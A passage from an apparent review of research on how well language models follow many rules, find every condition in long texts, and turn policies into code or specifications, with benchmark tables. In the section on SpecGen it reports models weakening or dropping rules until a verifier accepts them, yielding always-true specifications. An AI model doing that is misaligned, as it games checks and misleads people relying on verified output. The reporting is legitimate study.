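| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94% | 77% | 24% | 0% |
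| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92% | 71% | 31% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85% | 52% | 12% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 73% | 28% | 10% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 59% | 12% | 9% | 0.6% |

Only Qwen 27B comes close to its prediction. For the stronger models, the success rate per rule must have dropped as the list grew. If failures are independent, Sonnet 5's failure rate per rule was about 0.6% with 10 rules and 3.5% with 40. The true increase is probably larger, because the five fixed rules are harder than the others and make up half of a 10-rule list but only an eighth of a 40-rule list.

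Three of Gemini's 160 essays and one of Qwen 27B's followed all 80 rules, and no essay by any model followed all 120. The "hard floor" Eliav describes reflects the scoring more than the models, since a model that follows 95% of rules would also produce hardly any perfect essays at 80 rules. The all-conditions score is zero whether an essay breaks four rules or 60.

Eliav checked the five fixed rules separately and reports that they show the same collapse by 80 rules. These rules are the same at every list size, so harder rules can't explain their decline. The decline could still come from the essays getting harder to write, because dozens of compulsory words make it difficult to keep to a word count. Eliav's design can't separate that effect from a limit on how many rules a model can track.

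The number of rules mattered more than their presentation, with one exception. Gemini's compliance rate was 11 to 15 percentage points lower when 80 rules were written as running prose or as a table than when they were written as plain lines. Many of its failed responses contained no essay, only the end of what looked like an internal check of the rules. Such a response breaks nearly every rule at once, so the failures are far from independent.

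Eliav also moved the same list from the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, to the user's message. With 160 rules, the move raised the share of rules Claude Haiku followed by 6.6 percentage points and lowered Gemini's share by 8.7. It made no clear difference for Sonnet 5.

### Separating the number of rules from everything else

Unlike the essay and keyword tests, Kutomanov's word-replacement test doesn't make the writing harder as rules are added. He tested GPT-4o mini, which dates from July 2024, so the numbers are mainly useful as a demonstration of the method.

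Each task gives the model a list of rules and a shuffled text in which every word occurs equally often. In one published task, the text has 20 words, made up of four different nouns that occur five times each. One rule turns "james" into "hang" and another turns "reign" into "steal". Each of the ten occurrences of "james" or "reign" is a separate trial, scored as right or wrong. Code computes the correct answer and compares it with the model's line by line, so that a missing word in one line doesn't make all later lines count as wrong.

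Kutomanov ran 2,958 such tasks, with up to 10,240 words and 256 rules, and collected 642,430 trials. For each trial he knew the length of the text, the position of the word in the answer, the number of rules, the place of the relevant rule in the list, and the density, which is the share of distinct words in the text that have a rule.

He then fitted a statistical model to estimate what each factor costs when the others stay the same. It works with odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 95% success rate means odds of 19 to 1. The logarithm of the odds is a sum of separate contributions:

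$$\ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} = VS(v,s) + P(p) + M(m) + R(r) + b$$

Here π is the chance that the model makes a given replacement correctly, *v* is the text length, *s* is the word's position in the answer, *p* is the density, *m* is the number of rules and *r* is the rule's place in the list. The term *b* accounts for random differences in difficulty between tasks. Length and position share one term because their effects don't simply add up. In a long answer, the result depends mostly on whichever of the two is more limiting.

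Kutomanov didn't assume the shape of any contribution in advance. He divided each factor into ranges, estimated a separate value for each range, and only then looked for a curve that fitted. Translated into odds, his estimates are:

| Factor | Effect on the odds of a correct replacement |
|---|---|
| Text length | Little up to about 270 words, then each doubling divides the odds by about 5 at the start of the answer |
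| Position in the answer | Little at first, then each doubling divides the odds by about 14 |
| Density | Little while only a few percent of words have a rule, but the odds fall more than 10,000-fold when all do |
| Number of rules | Each doubling cuts the odds by about a third |
| Rule's place in the list | No real effect for the first eight rules; rules 65 to 128 have about a third of the first rule's odds |

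If a replacement near the start of the answer succeeds 99% of the time, doubling the number of rules lowers its success rate to about 98.5%, and doubling the length of an already long text lowers it to about 95%. Density can lower accuracy more than either. With eight rules, GPT-4o mini got about half of the replacements right in a text of eight different words, but practically all of them right in a longer text of 64 different words.

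Kutomanov's instruction capacity is the number of rules the model can hold before its share of correct replacements drops below a chosen level, with the other factors kept as easy as possible. For a level of 95%, the capacity is the 37 or 38 rules mentioned earlier. However, this is based on per-condition accuracy. If 37 rules each came up once and failures were independent, the model would get all 37 replacements right only 15% of the time.

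In 995 of the 2,958 tasks, GPT-4o mini also skipped, merged or added lines, or stopped before the end, and every replacement after that point counted as wrong. Doubling the length of the text multiplied the odds of this failure by about 11, and high density also made it much more likely. The number of rules made no difference when length and density were the same.

Collapses became more common as rules were added, and all nine tasks with 256 rules ended in collapse. But at a fixed density, more rules require more different words and therefore a longer text. Kutomanov attributes the collapses to the text, though a simpler experiment would have made the rules look like the cause. Similarly, a model that turns a long rulebook into a long program might lose track of which rules it has already covered, even if it could have applied each of them correctly.

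That last step is a guess, because copying a stream of nouns is very different from writing code. Kutomanov's method of separating the factors also relies on their effects being additive, and length and density are hard to separate because only a long text can have very low density. But the method could be applied to any current model, and it would show whether the number of rules still matters for a model that can include 5,000 keywords.

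### Which conditions fail first?

Studies disagree on whether models drop a policy's requirements or its prohibitions first. Gamage (2026) argues in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* that models drop prohibitions (omission constraints) before requirements (commission constraints).

Gamage kept the number of rules at eight and varied the length of the conversation. Models worked through a scripted software fault and, in the second turn, read a policy with three requirements and five prohibitions, all about formatting. After 5 to 25 turns, they wrote a long report on the fault, and code checked the report against the rules. Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points in 73% of reports at turn 5 and in 20% at turn 25, but it included the required incident number every time.

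The detailed results support a narrower claim. Gamage tested 12 models but recorded the results for each rule for only four, and one of those, Gemma 4 31B, hardly broke any rule. The other three broke the ban on bullet points more than any other ban. Mistral also increasingly ignored a ban on code blocks, while the bans on headings, the first person and the word "however" held in at least 87% of reports. The models also missed some requirements. For example, Qwen 3.5 put a compulsory tag at the end of only 17% to 47% of its reports.

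Mittal (2026) comes to nearly the opposite conclusion, according to Kutomanov's review. Mittal combined formatting rules with a second task of increasing difficulty, such as a chain of arithmetic problems, and found that models followed the rules 2% to 21% less often. Compliance with prohibitions hardly fell, while compliance with requirements that apply at the end of the answer fell most, by up to 50%.

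One study lengthened the conversation and the other gave the models a harder parallel task, so their results can both be right. They also agree on one point, because the tag Qwen left out belonged at the end of its reports. As for the bans, a model writing a long report on a software fault is far more likely to use bullet points than the word "however". A ban on something the model would rarely write anyway is easy to keep, no matter how long the conversation gets.

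Vasileva's results also suggest that dividing constraints into requirements and prohibitions is wrong, because compliance declines at very different rates within each group. Models avoided a single forbidden word in 98% of texts when that was the only constraint, and in 90% on average over all loads. Never using the same word twice is also a prohibition, but it requires the model to keep track of everything it has written, and it was among the constraints that declined fastest. Among requirements, compliance fell from 98% to 80% for including given words, and from 99% to 50% for making the first letters of the sentences spell a word.

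Vasileva also gave the models pairs of contradictory constraints. When they had to include a word that contained a forbidden letter, they included the word in 73% of cases and never obeyed the ban. But when a ban on digits clashed with a demand for numbers, they obeyed the ban in 91% of cases and never met the demand.

Many failures on the constraints that need tracking were near misses, such as writing 48 words when the constraint was 50. In these cases, the model neither dropped the constraint nor merged it with another. Scores from writing tests therefore combine counting errors with lost conditions, whereas a policy condition such as "within 14 days" doesn't require the model to count as it writes.

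Gamage can't say for certain why models stopped following the ban on bullet points. Attention dilution is one possible cause, since the policy was further and further back in the input and failures increased with the number of tokens. But once a model has used bullet points, its earlier replies are examples of breaking the rule, just as earlier replies with the incident number are examples of following one. The content of the added text also mattered. In the two models Gamage tested on this point, descriptions of cloud-computing tools reduced compliance more than neutral descriptions of similar length.

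Gamage does all checks with code, which is a considerable advantage in long conversations. SEQUOR, a test with 50-turn conversations, relies on a judge model instead. Kutomanov reports that even with a single constraint, accuracy fell by more than 11% over the conversation, but that the judge wrongly rejected 11.5% of correct answers. The data don't show whether the judge made more mistakes as the conversations grew. Other judges err in the opposite direction, such as the one Harada and colleagues used, which passed far too many answers.

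The wording of the judge's prompt and the choice of judge model can also change the result. In FollowBench, which tests up to five constraints, the judge agreed with human experts in 88% of cases with one prompt and 67% with another. In a test that adds requirements over the course of a dialogue, GPT-4o and Gemini each gave higher marks to their own answers.

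## Why can a model find one fact but fail to list every condition?

Most tests of how many conditions a model can follow give it a ready-made list of rules. A returns policy rarely contains such a list. Its conditions appear in paragraphs alongside opening hours and delivery prices, so the model has to find them all before it can follow them. High scores on needle-in-a-haystack tests, which ask for a single fact, don't show that a model can do this.

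When a model looks up one fact, the question contains a cue, such as the word "clothing", that leads it to the right passage. A request to list every condition has no such cue. The model has to judge whether each sentence states a condition, keep track of what it has already listed and decide when to stop. It can easily stop too early, because a list of nine conditions out of ten looks complete and nothing in the policy shows that one is missing.

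Listing all conditions is an aggregation task, meaning the answer depends on every relevant item in the input. Counting them is also an aggregation task and is easier to score, so much of the evidence comes from counting.

### Counting over a whole text

*OOLONG* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark with a synthetic part and a real part. The synthetic part strings together thousands of short items, such as text messages that may be spam or film reviews that may be positive or negative. Each item has a date and a user ID but no label, so the model has to work out which messages are spam. It must then answer questions such as how many messages are spam, which user sent the most spam, or whether spam was more common before a certain date. Each item is easy to label on its own, and Bertsch and colleagues removed the few that two weaker models both got wrong, less than 1% of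 any dataset.

The real part uses transcripts of *Critical Role*, a show in which actors play Dungeons & Dragons. Fans have recorded the dice rolls and spells by hand, and their records serve as the answer key. A model must report how many rolls an episode contains, or which spells more than one character cast. One episode is about 55,000 tokens long, and much of it is chatter irrelevant to the question. The relevant items are also harder to recognise. In one scene the players call out a string of numbers, only seven of which are rolls. In another, a player takes back a roll and repeats it, so the two rolls count as one.

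Scores are out of 100:

| Model | Synthetic, 8,000 tokens | Synthetic, 32,000 | Synthetic, 128,000 | Real, 55,000 | Real, 118,000 | Real, 175,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9 | 81.9 | 62.4 | 64.7 | 55.0 | 54.1 |
| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 76.1 | 46.4 | 58.7 | 45.7 | 36.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4 | 55.7 | 48.0 | 50.6 | 33.0 | 26.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.8 | 47.3 | 23.1 | 45.7 | 32.2 | 25.4 |
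| DeepSeek-R1 | 13.9 | 12.9 | 11.9 | 47.9 | 27.4 | 20.8 |

Here too, longer inputs contain more text messages. An input of 8,000 tokens holds about 130, and one of 128,000 tokens holds roughly 2,100.

The scoring exaggerates the decline on some questions. When the answer is a number, the score depends on how far the model's count ŷ is from the correct count *y*:

$$\text{score} = 0.75^{\,|y-\hat{y}|}$$

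An answer that is off by one scores 0.75, and one that is off by ten scores 0.06. Suppose half of the messages are spam and a model overlooks 1% of the spam at every length. It will be off by about one message in the short input and about ten in the long one, so its score falls from about 0.75 to about 0.06 even though its error rate is the same. Other questions are less sensitive to missed messages. For example, a model can miss a fifth of them and still name the most common label correctly.

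To check whether the models were mislabelling items, Bertsch and colleagues wrote the correct label next to each one, so the models only had to find and count them. Four models' scores rose by 0.8 to 10.9 points, and the gain was not consistently larger in longer inputs. Wrong labels therefore explain little of the decline in scores as inputs get longer. If this carries over to policies, models have less trouble recognising that a sentence is a condition than keeping track of a hundred conditions. However, a sentence in a policy can be harder to classify than a spam message.

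In many of the failures, the model gave no answer. DeepSeek-R1 tried to label every item in its reasoning, and in 56% of the attempts that Bertsch and colleagues sampled, it never gave an answer. At 256,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro used up its output allowance on 64% of the synthetic questions without answering. Writing down every item is the safest way to count them, but it also uses up the output allowance fastest. GPT-5.2 more often declined to answer. It attempted 32% of the questions at that length and got 53% of those right. GPT-5 attempted 83% and got 45% of those right, so it gave more than twice as many correct answers overall. Telling GPT-5-nano to reason harder helped only with inputs of up to about 64,000 tokens.

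### What newer models score

Sandlund (2026), in *Trained Agentic Context Management*, ran GPT-5.4 on both OOLONG's synthetic part and RULER. Eight of RULER's 13 types of task are needle tests, so it mostly measures lookup:

| GPT-5.4, average score | 10,000 tokens | 20,000 | 40,000 | 80,000 | 160,000 | 320,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RULER | 95% | 94% | 95% | 95% | 93% | 95% |
| OOLONG, synthetic | 72% | 67% | 60% | 54% | 56% | 48% |

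Random guessing would score between 16% and 23% on the OOLONG questions. Sandlund used only 30 questions per length, so the small rise at 160,000 tokens is probably noise, but the gap between the two rows is far too large to be noise.

*LCM* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 on inputs of up to a million tokens, and it scored below 20 at the longest lengths when reading the text directly. In *LongHarness Bench* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored 64% on 50 OOLONG questions at 128,000 tokens, about the same as Gemini 3 Pro in the earlier table. It scored 70% to 86% when software around the model let it search the text, run code or hand parts of the text to further model calls. GPT-5 gained about as much from such help in *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026), rising from 59% to 81%. These gains suggest that the models can handle individual items but lose track of the whole set.

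A claims reviewer with a medical record of 150 visits has to work out what happened and in what order, and no single passage answers that, as Wisedocs' *Benchmarking LLMs For Medical Document Work* explains. Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA* tests newer models on this task. It measures accuracy, the share of answers in which nothing contradicts the record, and completeness, the share that leave out nothing important. GPT-6.2 Sol had the best accuracy, at 98.9%, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the best completeness, at 64.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest combined score, but only 43.9% of its answers were both complete and free of contradictions.

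The strongest current models rarely contradict a long record but often leave something out. An answer that omits one important point presumably fails as a whole, as with all-conditions accuracy, so the 35% figure is not the share of facts that are missing. The figures also come from the harder questions in the set and don't show how completeness changes with length.

### Extracting every fact from news

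Counting questions show that a model went wrong but not which items it lost. In an extraction test, the model lists every item it found, so the tester can check the list against an answer key.

Lairgi, Moncla and colleagues (2025), in *ATOM*, combined increasing numbers of opening paragraphs from *New York Times* articles about Covid-19 into one input. Five models had to extract all the facts in two forms. An atomic fact is a short sentence with one piece of information. A 5-tuple splits a fact into a subject, a relation, an object, a start time and an end time. "John Doe was the CEO of X from January 2025 to January 2026" fills all five fields. A 5-tuple resembles a condition in a policy, where a product type, a time limit and a rule about opened goods have to stay together.

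Lairgi and colleagues measured exhaustivity, the share of facts in the answer key that the model extracted. As the text grew longer, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3-mini and Mistral Large extracted a smaller share of both atomic facts and 5-tuples. Claude Sonnet 4 kept up its share of atomic facts, but its share of 5-tuples fell. Apparently, a model can still list what happened but fail to record who did what and when.

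Claude Sonnet 4 had an advantage, though, because Lairgi and colleagues used it to draft the answer key, which people then corrected. If the reviewers missed some of the facts that Sonnet 4 tends to overlook, those facts aren't in the key, and the model looks more thorough than it is.

To keep exhaustivity for atomic facts above 80%, Lairgi and colleagues chose pieces of under 400 tokens, or about 300 words. The instructions added 1,400 tokens, so the losses became serious in inputs of about 2,000 tokens. An OOLONG input of 128,000 tokens is 64 times as long, so a full context window can't explain losses at this size. The number of facts is a likelier cause, since each added paragraph brought more facts and made the answer longer, but Lairgi and colleagues didn't vary length and the number of facts separately.

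Even from single paragraphs, GPT-4.1 extracted only 41% of the facts, and only 18% with the right times. When the same paragraphs were already split into atomic facts, it extracted 72%, and 35% with the right times. A 5-tuple with a missing or wrong time is like a returns rule without its deadline, or with another product's deadline. Exhaustivity counts both as failures without distinguishing omitted details from swapped ones.

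The losses also varied from run to run. When GPT-4.1 extracted 5-tuples from the same paragraphs twice, only about a fifth of the distinct 5-tuples appeared in both sets. Some of the difference may be wording, but it seems likely that the model overlooks different facts each time.

### Extracting requirements from a specification

In *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications*, Tagliaferro, Guindani and colleagues (2026) used texts that are closer to a policy than news articles are, because they contain conditions that must be obeyed. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro informal descriptions of three systems in which robots work with people. One delivers coffee, one carries goods for a user, and one works in a factory. The model had to list every requirement as a separate sentence, such as "The robot shall...". The researchers had written their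 own lists by hand, with 71 requirements in total. For each system, they showed the model the lists for the other two as examples.

| System | Requirements in the answer key | Requirements the model wrote | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee delivery | 19 | 16 | 6 (32%) |
| User-guided transport | 26 | 15 | 15 (58%) |
| Factory | 26 | 24 | 7 (27%) |
| Total | 71 | 55 | 28 (39%) |

The model found 43 of the 71 requirements, a recall of 60.6%. Tagliaferro and colleagues give more prominence to 81.8%, but this is the share of the 55 requirements the model listed that fully or partly match one in the key. It doesn't account for the requirements the model left out.

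Most of the 28 missing requirements were probably omitted rather than merged into others, judging by how the lists were matched. A judge model could link one generated requirement to several in the key, and it could call a match partial if the intent was similar but the scope was broader or narrower. If the generating model had merged a rule on battery charge and a rule on human fatigue into "the robot must monitor the state of the system", the judge should have linked that sentence to both rules as a partial match, and neither would have counted as missed.

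Any merged requirements would be among the 21 partial matches, but Tagliaferro and colleagues don't count merges. The 45 generated requirements cover 43 from the key, so merging is unlikely to have been widespread unless the model also split many other requirements. It did split some, often breaking one transport operation in the factory description into several small handling steps.

The model captured the main sequence of events, such as where the robot goes and what it carries, but often dropped the conditions around it, including those that prevent endless loops, guarantee that a task finishes or detect a failure. It missed the battery and fatigue constraints entirely in the user-guided transport system, though it included such constraints for the other two systems. It also added plausible requirements that the descriptions didn't contain, such as a safe following distance. The gift rule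 in the returns policy is a similar side condition, so a model may be more likely to drop it than the time limits.

This experiment can't show whether length matters, because each description existed in only one version. The number of requirements doesn't explain the differences between the systems, since the transport and factory systems had 26 each and the model missed more than twice as many in one as in the other. The 60.6% figure is rough because the experiment used three descriptions, one model and a judge that can make mistakes.

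### Noticing what is missing

A model that could spot its own omissions could repair them. Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested a simpler version of this skill in *AbsenceBench*. They gave models a text and a copy missing about a tenth of its lines, and asked for the missing lines. The texts were poems, number sequences and proposed changes to software code. In one code example, a table lists replacements for three special characters, and the copy lacks the line for the second. A model that drops a condition from a returns program makes much the same change.

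The score is an F1 score, as in GraphWalks, so a model can't do well by copying out the whole text. The average input was only about 5,000 tokens:

| Model | Poems | Number sequences | Code changes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 | 71.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 | 69.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
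| GPT-4o | 38.4 | 48.1 | 39.4 | 42.0 |

No model scored above 40 at finding lines deleted from the code changes. Fu and colleagues then reversed the task for three models. They inserted lines from *Harry Potter* into the poems and code changes as often as they had deleted lines, and asked the models to list the inserted lines. All three scored about 99.5 on the poems and at least 86 on the code changes. Scores on the deletion task were 56.9% lower on average.

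Fu and colleagues suspect that attention is responsible, because a model can attend to the tokens of an inserted line, but a deleted line leaves no tokens in the copy. They tested the idea by putting a marker wherever a line was missing, and the scores rose by 35.7% on average. This fits their explanation, but the marker also makes the task much easier, because the model only has to find each marker and look up the corresponding line in the original.

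Extra reasoning improved performance by only 7.9% and used about 8,000 additional tokens per answer, more than the input. Longer poems were clearly harder, but the link between length and difficulty was weak for number sequences and code. The models also did worse when fewer lines were missing. Fu and colleagues think that scattered single gaps interrupt the model more often than a few long ones. This makes it harder to check a program against a policy, because a strong model will typically have dropped only one or two conditions.

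The newest of these models date from the first half of 2025, and current ones would probably score higher. The deleted lines were also not the models' own omissions, and the remaining lines were identical to those in the original. A program is written so differently from the policy it implements that a model can't compare the two line by line. But it can go through the policy and check whether the program handles each condition. The model then has a specific condition to look up each time, instead of having to notice that something is missing. This works only if the model doesn't skip any conditions in the policy, as it might when asked to list them.

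### More that counts in the same space

At 320,000 tokens, GPT-5.4 scored 95% on RULER and 48% on OOLONG. Most RULER questions depend on a few lines of the input, while the synthetic OOLONG questions depend on nearly all of it. So a text of the same length is harder for a model when the answer depends on more of it.

Pham and colleagues found a similar difference within one model. They wrote four tasks with inputs of roughly 100,000 tokens. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol had to follow a chain of eight calculations through 320 shuffled records, where the result of each step gave the value to look for in the next. It got 94% of these exactly right. In another, it had to name all the people, out of 160, who met several conditions at once. Five did, and the evidence for each was spread over several documents. The model succeeded 58% of the time on this task, and 44% of the time when it had to find all 15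 memos, out of 700, that contradicted something in the others.

The chain has a cue at every step, while the other two tasks require the model to consider every person or memo before it can be sure that its list is complete. Only complete and exact answers count as correct, so the model must make eight correct choices for the chain and fifteen for the memos. This difference accounts for only a small part of the gap. If choices were independent, a model with the chain's implied success rate of 99.2% per step would get all 15 memos right 89% of the time. Spotting a contradiction between memos is also harder than matching a value, which may explain much of the rest.

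Some comparisons don't support density as the explanation. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 64% on OOLONG and 62% on LongBench-v2, a test of similar length whose questions mostly depend on a few passages. Within OOLONG, GPT-5 scored 46 on both 128,000 tokens of dense synthetic text and 118,000 tokens of sparser game transcripts. Claude Sonnet 4 did better on the dense text, and DeepSeek-R1 did much worse on it. The sparse material is harder in other ways. Counting dice rolls in a rambling conversation requires more interpretation than counting spam, which can cancel out the advantage of having fewer relevant lines.

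When two texts are the same length, the denser one contains more items, so comparing them can't separate the effect of density from that of condition count. Kutomanov's word-replacement test could separate them, and OOLONG's synthetic part has the material for a similar test. Some of its questions cover every message in a text and others cover only the messages of a few named users, so the same text can serve for both kinds of question. The narrower questions add a step, though, because the model has to pick out the right users before it counts.

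## What happens when the document is turned into code or tests?

Once a model has found the conditions in a policy, it still has to turn them into program branches that fit together. Most studies of this step count failed tests, so they rarely show whether the model omitted a condition or merged two. The clearest evidence of merging comes from the opposite task, where a model reads a short program and describes what each branch does.

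### One rule for three branches

The three-branch program whose rules a model merged, in the study by Huang and colleagues, takes two whole numbers and apparently looks for a common divisor. A precise specification needs a rule for the result of each branch:

```java
result == -1
result == (num1 > num2 ? num1 : num2)
num1 % result == 0 && num2 % result == 0
```

One branch returns −1, another returns the larger number, and the remaining one returns a number that divides both without a remainder. The model wrote this instead:

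```java
Integer.MIN_VALUE <= result && result <= Integer.MAX_VALUE
```

Suppose the divisor branch receives 12 and 18. The precise rule accepts only 1, 2, 3, 6 and their negatives, while the model's rule also accepts 5 or two billion. (Even the precise rule is loose if the program is meant to return the greatest common divisor, since it accepts 2 as readily as 6.)

The verifier accepted this rule because no result can violate it, and it accepts an empty specification for the same reason. It catches rules that are too strict but not ones that are too loose. A specification for the returns program might require only that the result be "refuse", "refund" or "store credit". The correct program satisfies it, but so do the merged program, the version without the gift rule and the version with swapped time limits.

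SpecGen, the earlier tool that Huang and colleagues examined, sends the verifier's error messages back to the model so it can correct the specification. They report that on complex programs, models tend to weaken or drop rules until the verifier accepts the specification. Of the specifications that passed with GPT-3.5-turbo, 25% to 33% had no rule for the program's result or only one that is always true. With DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, the share was still 13% to 19%. Some of the merging may therefore come from a procedure that rewards loose rules.

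When Huang and colleagues asked models to list every path through 81 programs, GPT-3.5-turbo missed only 1.1% of the paths and GPT-5 missed 0.4%. GPT-3.5-turbo often got the details wrong, describing only 67% of the paths correctly, compared with 91% for GPT-5. But it rarely missed a path entirely, so it mostly dropped branches when it had to cover all of them in one specification.

Path2Spec, Huang and colleagues' method, uses this ability. A model first lists the paths, each with the inputs that lead to it and the result it produces. It then writes a specification for one path at a time. The verifier checks each one, and the model gets up to five rounds to correct it. Software joins the specifications one by one and runs the verifier after each addition. If this fails, the software splits the program at its first branch and repeats the procedure on each half.

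Huang and colleagues compared the results with 173 pairs of input and output rules written by people. A pair is complete if it covers at least the same inputs and restricts the result at least as tightly. It is incomplete if it is looser than the human version without being stricter in any respect:

| Model | Complete, whole program at once | Complete, path by path | Incomplete among verified pairs, whole program at once | Incomplete among verified pairs, path by path |
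|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 24% | 45% | 35% | 20% |
| Qwen-Plus | 25% | 48% | 31% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23% | 58% | 17% | 12% |
| GPT-5 | 45% | 66% | 16% | 6% |

Working path by path helped every model, including GPT-5, which wrote an incomplete pair in about one in six verified attempts when it handled the whole program at once. Extra attempts explain only part of the gain. Without correction rounds, GPT-5 produced verified specifications for 66% of 385 programs when working path by path and 51% with SpecGen, using about the same number of tokens. None of the verified path-by-path specifications from these single attempts were empty. Correction rounds raised the path-by-path success rate to 84%.

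The programs in the two main test sets average 13 and 20 lines, so input length can't be causing these merges. Huang and colleagues changed only how much the model had to describe at once, keeping the length and the number of branches the same. Their models also had an easier starting point than a model reading a policy, because code marks its branches explicitly. In prose, the model has to find the branches first, and when Tagliaferro and colleagues asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to do that, it missed 39% of the requirements.

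### Missing rules and wrong connectives

A Microsoft study, *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Iyer, Khetharpal and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to turning a policy into a program. It had models convert written rules for customer-service centres into a graph of linked actions that software can run. One rule gives waiting customers in the US 10 more points of priority every 10 seconds for three minutes, then ends the conversation if nobody has resolved it.

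The 635 test rules have between 1 and 15 branches. In the simplest version, the model receives the rule, the platform's whole vocabulary and many worked examples, about 19,000 tokens in all, and writes the complete graph in one call. An extra branch hardly changes the length of this input, but it adds conditions and makes the output longer. GPT-5.3-chat got all the conditions right for about 93% of rules with one or two pairs of conditions and actions, and for almost none with more than 15 pairs.

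Iyer and colleagues argue that the models read the rules well but lose details when they have to write many connected parts at once. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the right set of actions for 99.5% of the rules but got every detail of those actions right for only 90%. For GPT-5.3-chat, the figures were 82% and 62.5%. The best support for their argument is a version in which the model reads the same vocabulary but writes a much more compact description, which ordinary code expands into the full graph. In that version, GPT-5.3-chat's accuracy on conditions rose from 56.5% to 79.4%, although it had just as much to read.

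The full pipeline adds another step at the start, in which the model picks the parts of the vocabulary that the rule needs. Iyer and colleagues then sorted the errors of all four models by kind:

| Errors per 100 prompts | One call | Pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Missing rules | 12.6 | 5.7 |
| Wrong exclusions, such as "everyone except" | 8.3 | 3.7 |
| Invalid output format | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| AND and OR confused | 6.3 to 7.2 in every version | 6.3 to 7.2 in every version |
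| Actions in the wrong order | 12.5 | 9.1 |

Missing rules fell by more than half when the model had less to write. Exclusions also improved, because the model no longer had to write out the logic for them. To exclude three regions, the full graph needs three separate tests joined by AND, while in the compact version the model lists the regions once and the code builds the tests. The code can't correct a confused connective, so if the model writes OR where the rule requires AND, the full graph will contain the same error.

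The split suggests that omissions depend on how much the model has to write, while confused connectives depend on whether it has worked out how the conditions relate. Where merging belongs is less clear, because Iyer and colleagues didn't count merges. A merge can arise from an omission, as when a program omits the check for product type and so applies the same time limit to electronics and clothing. It can also arise from wrong grouping. The policy accepts "electronics within 14 days, or clothing within 30 days". If the model groups this as "electronics or clothing, within 14 or 30 days", both products get 30 days, although every condition is still there.

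Path2Spec's results suggest that dividing the work reduces merging too. But Path2Spec gives each branch its own call, whereas the Microsoft pipeline still writes all the branches of a rule in a single call, only more compactly. That may be why confused connectives didn't become rarer there. Dividing the work doesn't guarantee that nothing is dropped, either. When Iyer and colleagues had a model plan the graph first and fill it in later, the parts it used to drop while writing the graph went missing while it filled in the plan.

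The counts are rough. Claude Opus 4.6 judged each graph, and Iyer and colleagues sorted the failures by looking for keywords in its explanations. They compared the judge with people on 100 graphs and found 91% agreement on whether a graph was valid, but they didn't check the error categories this way. The averages also hide large differences between models. Missing rules made up 76% of the failures of the model that did worst with a single call, so that model probably accounts for much of the improvement. The strongest model's failures were almost all errors of logic. So omissions may become rarer as models improve, leaving the errors that the pipeline didn't reduce.

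### Adding requirements to the same program

Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026), in *Constraint decay*, tested what happens when a program has to do the same thing under more requirements. They had agents build a web service from scratch, with articles, comments and user profiles, and kept the description of its 19 operations the same throughout. For each finished service, 291 automatic checks tested its behavior, regardless of how its code was written.

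Every task named a web framework, which is a library that handles requests. On top of that, Dente and colleagues added up to three structural requirements. The code might have to follow an architecture with four separate layers, use a particular database (PostgreSQL or SQLite), or reach the database through a particular library instead of writing queries directly. Across eight frameworks this gave 80 tasks, and each agent tried each task three times. The table gives the share of checks passed, and the last two columns give the share of attempts that passed every check and met every requirement:

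| Agent and model | No added requirement | One | Two | Three | Fully correct, none added | Fully correct, three added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-SWE-Agent, GPT-5-mini | 52% | 47% | 27% | 24% | 25% | 4% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5-mini | 66% | 63% | 57% | 52% | 63% | 33% |
| Mini-SWE-Agent, Qwen3-Coder-Next | 86% | 66% | 53% | 46% | 46% | 6% |
| OpenHands, Qwen3-Coder-Next | 73% | 52% | 43% | 28% | 46% | 4% |
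| Mini-SWE-Agent, MiniMax-M2.5 | 89% | 93% | 67% | 58% | 58% | 25% |
| OpenHands, MiniMax-M2.5 | 96% | 97% | 87% | 79% | 42% | 8% |
| Mini-SWE-Agent, Kimi-K2.5 | 85% | 71% | 63% | 54% | 67% | 33% |
| Mini-SWE-Agent, GPT-5.2 | 78% | 49% | 27% | 48% | 58% | 25% |

Mini-SWE-Agent is a program of about 100 lines that lets a model type commands, while OpenHands adds tools for editing, searching and keeping track of tasks. MiniMax-M2.5, Kimi-K2.5 and GPT-5.2 were tested on only 16 of the 80 tasks to save money. These eight combinations of model and program lost an average of 30 percentage points as the number of added requirements rose from zero to three. A weaker model, Qwen3-235B, started below 30% and ended near zero.

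Agents rarely forgot requirements as the list got longer. Dente and colleagues scored an attempt as zero if it ignored a structural requirement, but dropping this penalty changed no combination's score by more than 2.7 points. They also had GPT-5.2 sort two models' failures by cause. Ignored requirements caused 1% of Qwen3-Coder-Next's failures and none of MiniMax-M2.5's. About 71% of failures were logic errors, where the service ran but gave wrong answers. Half of MiniMax-M2.5's logic errors occurred because one framework, Fastify, rejects certain requests that have no content.

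The kind of requirement also mattered more than the number of requirements. Dente and colleagues compared pairs of tasks that differed in only one requirement. Requiring PostgreSQL lowered scores by 19 points, SQLite by 14 and the layered architecture by 9. The two database libraries lowered them by between 0.6 and 1.5 points, which is within the margin of error. For GPT-5.2, requiring the library even raised scores, probably because it specified how the code should access the database. Average scores ranged from 51% with Express to 19% with Hono, although the choice of framework doesn't change the number of requirements.

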